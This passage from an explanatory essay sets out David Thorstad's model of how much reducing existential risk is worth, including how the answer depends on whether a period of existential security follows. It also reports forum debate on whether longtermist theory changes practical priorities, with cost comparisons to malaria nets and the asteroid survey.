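Multiplying both sides by 1 − *r* gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting the new series from the old one leaves *rV* = *v*(1 − *r*), so

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it secures the century itself, worth *v*, and the future after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

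*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk gives people more to prevent but leaves a shorter future to save. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of having five centuries, which is worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point to the chance of having 50 centuries, which is worth the same. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

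When the risk is 20%, the five centuries at stake contain 50 billion lives, at ten billion per century. That is about six times the number of people alive now, compared with the usual figure of about 12,000 times. Todd had thought that existential risk would become the top priority only for a donor who valued future generations at least ten times as much as the present one. So if the risk is high and stays high, even a convinced longtermist might not meet Todd's threshold.

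Thorstad found that other changes to the model raised the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the risk were 20% per century, an action that cut it by a tenth in every future century would be worth five-ninths as much as the present century. Assuming that each century is worth more than the one before raises the value of reducing risk a great deal when the risk is low, but not when it is high. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 5 million times the present century at a constant risk of 0.02%, but only 4.5 times at 20%.

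In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the same reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom argued in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives, because the Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> people over the next billion years. But that reduction would be an enormous achievement, since to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to bring the risk below about two in a million every century.

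He also revised the source of Lifland's figure for engineered disease, a cost-effectiveness estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. Under the estimate's most favourable assumptions, the programme would cost between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. If the risk from all causes is 20% a century and the programme helps only this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

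### Existential security restores the larger figure

Reducing this century's risk is worth far more if the danger eventually passes. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. If humanity reaches the safe period, it can expect to survive another 999 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. Humanity would then have an 80% chance of surviving the next century, so the expected gain is about 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or 16 centuries. If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same cut would add only a tenth of a century.

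The table gives Thorstad's results for the same cut, in multiples of the value of one century.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The astronomical figures therefore require the risk to be high but brief, with nearly complete safety afterwards. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The one who faces this risk for a weekend should do a great deal to survive it, while the one who faces it for a year will almost certainly die whatever she does and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

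Thorstad doubts that existential security is coming. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its technology. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how greater wisdom would lower the risk enough. For example, if a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction, but lowering the risk from 20% to 0.01% would require a 2,000-fold reduction.

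He takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

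*High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period, because a single AI-backed authority might be able to prevent every later catastrophe. This is probably the most important argument for people who expect powerful AI within a decade or so, and leaving it out limits what they can learn from Thorstad's conclusion. The argument is also uncomfortable for longtermists, because an authority that powerful could lock in its own values.

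A forum commenter thought the alternatives to existential security were no easier to believe. Humanity could hardly have survived thousands of centuries with a 20% risk in each, so if the risk is that high now, it must have risen recently. Predicting that it will then stay high until humanity dies out is also a bold claim. Another commenter, replying to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, complained that academic critics such as Thorstad don't allow enough for the chance that their models are wrong. Someone who gives only a 10% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century should still value the cut in the table at about 16 centuries. They would have to be almost certain that lasting safety is impossible to value it at close to a tenth of a century.

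### Whether the theory matters

In autumn 2025, soon after *Essays on Longtermism* came out, a writer on the EA Forum argued that people should talk less about longtermism. Like Nanda and Alexander, the writer thought most high-priority work didn't depend on it, though work on better futures probably did. Even for that work, the writer thought people would learn more by asking which actions have predictable, lasting and good effects than by debating whether longtermism is true. The writer thought a book on space governance would be more useful than another on longtermism, and that once researchers worked out the details, they might recommend things other people already want, such as stronger institutions and limits on concentrated power.

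Thorstad's model supports part of this. Two longtermists who agree about the value of future people can differ more than a thousandfold about the value of preventing extinction if they disagree about how long the danger will last. Arguments about the moral importance of the future would not settle that disagreement.

Thornley replied that concern for future people does affect priorities, even if those people needn't live in the distant future. On the more optimistic of his and Shulman's figures, reducing existential risk costs about $9,000 per living person saved, roughly twice as much as malaria nets. The writer answered that few people ignore future generations altogether. A more common alternative to longtermism is to give people less weight the later they live, and reducing existential risk tends to look good as long as the discount is small.

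The discount rate doesn't have to be very small. If 100 million people are born each year and each year's births count 1% less than the last, all future births together count as much as about 10 billion lives. Adding them to the eight billion people now alive more than doubles the value of preventing extinction, which is enough to bring Thornley's figure level with the one for nets. At 0.1% a year, future births would count as much as 100 billion lives. A donor could reject longtermism, discount the future at either rate and still reasonably choose to fund work on existential risk. At the 1% rate, though, she would have little reason to build an archive for people living in a thousand years.

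Other readers defended longtermism by pointing to its influence. One thought Open Philanthropy's work on AI and biosecurity was hard to explain without longtermist writing, and believed that this writing had influenced most of the people who made important technical contributions to AI safety. The writer agreed that it had motivated many people, but saw a 10–40% chance that it had put off others who would have done useful work. Another reader expected longtermism to matter more once governments had taken the cheap opportunities to reduce existential risk, perhaps within a few decades. Longtermists would then be left with aims that few others share, such as making the future large and not spreading wild animal suffering to other planets.

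In December 2025, *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?* criticised longtermism as "boring, disappointing, overly philosophical, and insufficiently practical". Thorstad's own example of a decision in which the far future may have outweighed everything else is the American asteroid survey, which has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, for $70 million. But people alive now also had a good reason to pay for it. An asteroid of that size hits the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries. If an impact would kill 100 million people and a warning could save them all, the survey saves about 17,000 expected lives in a century, at roughly $4,200 each. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about the same.
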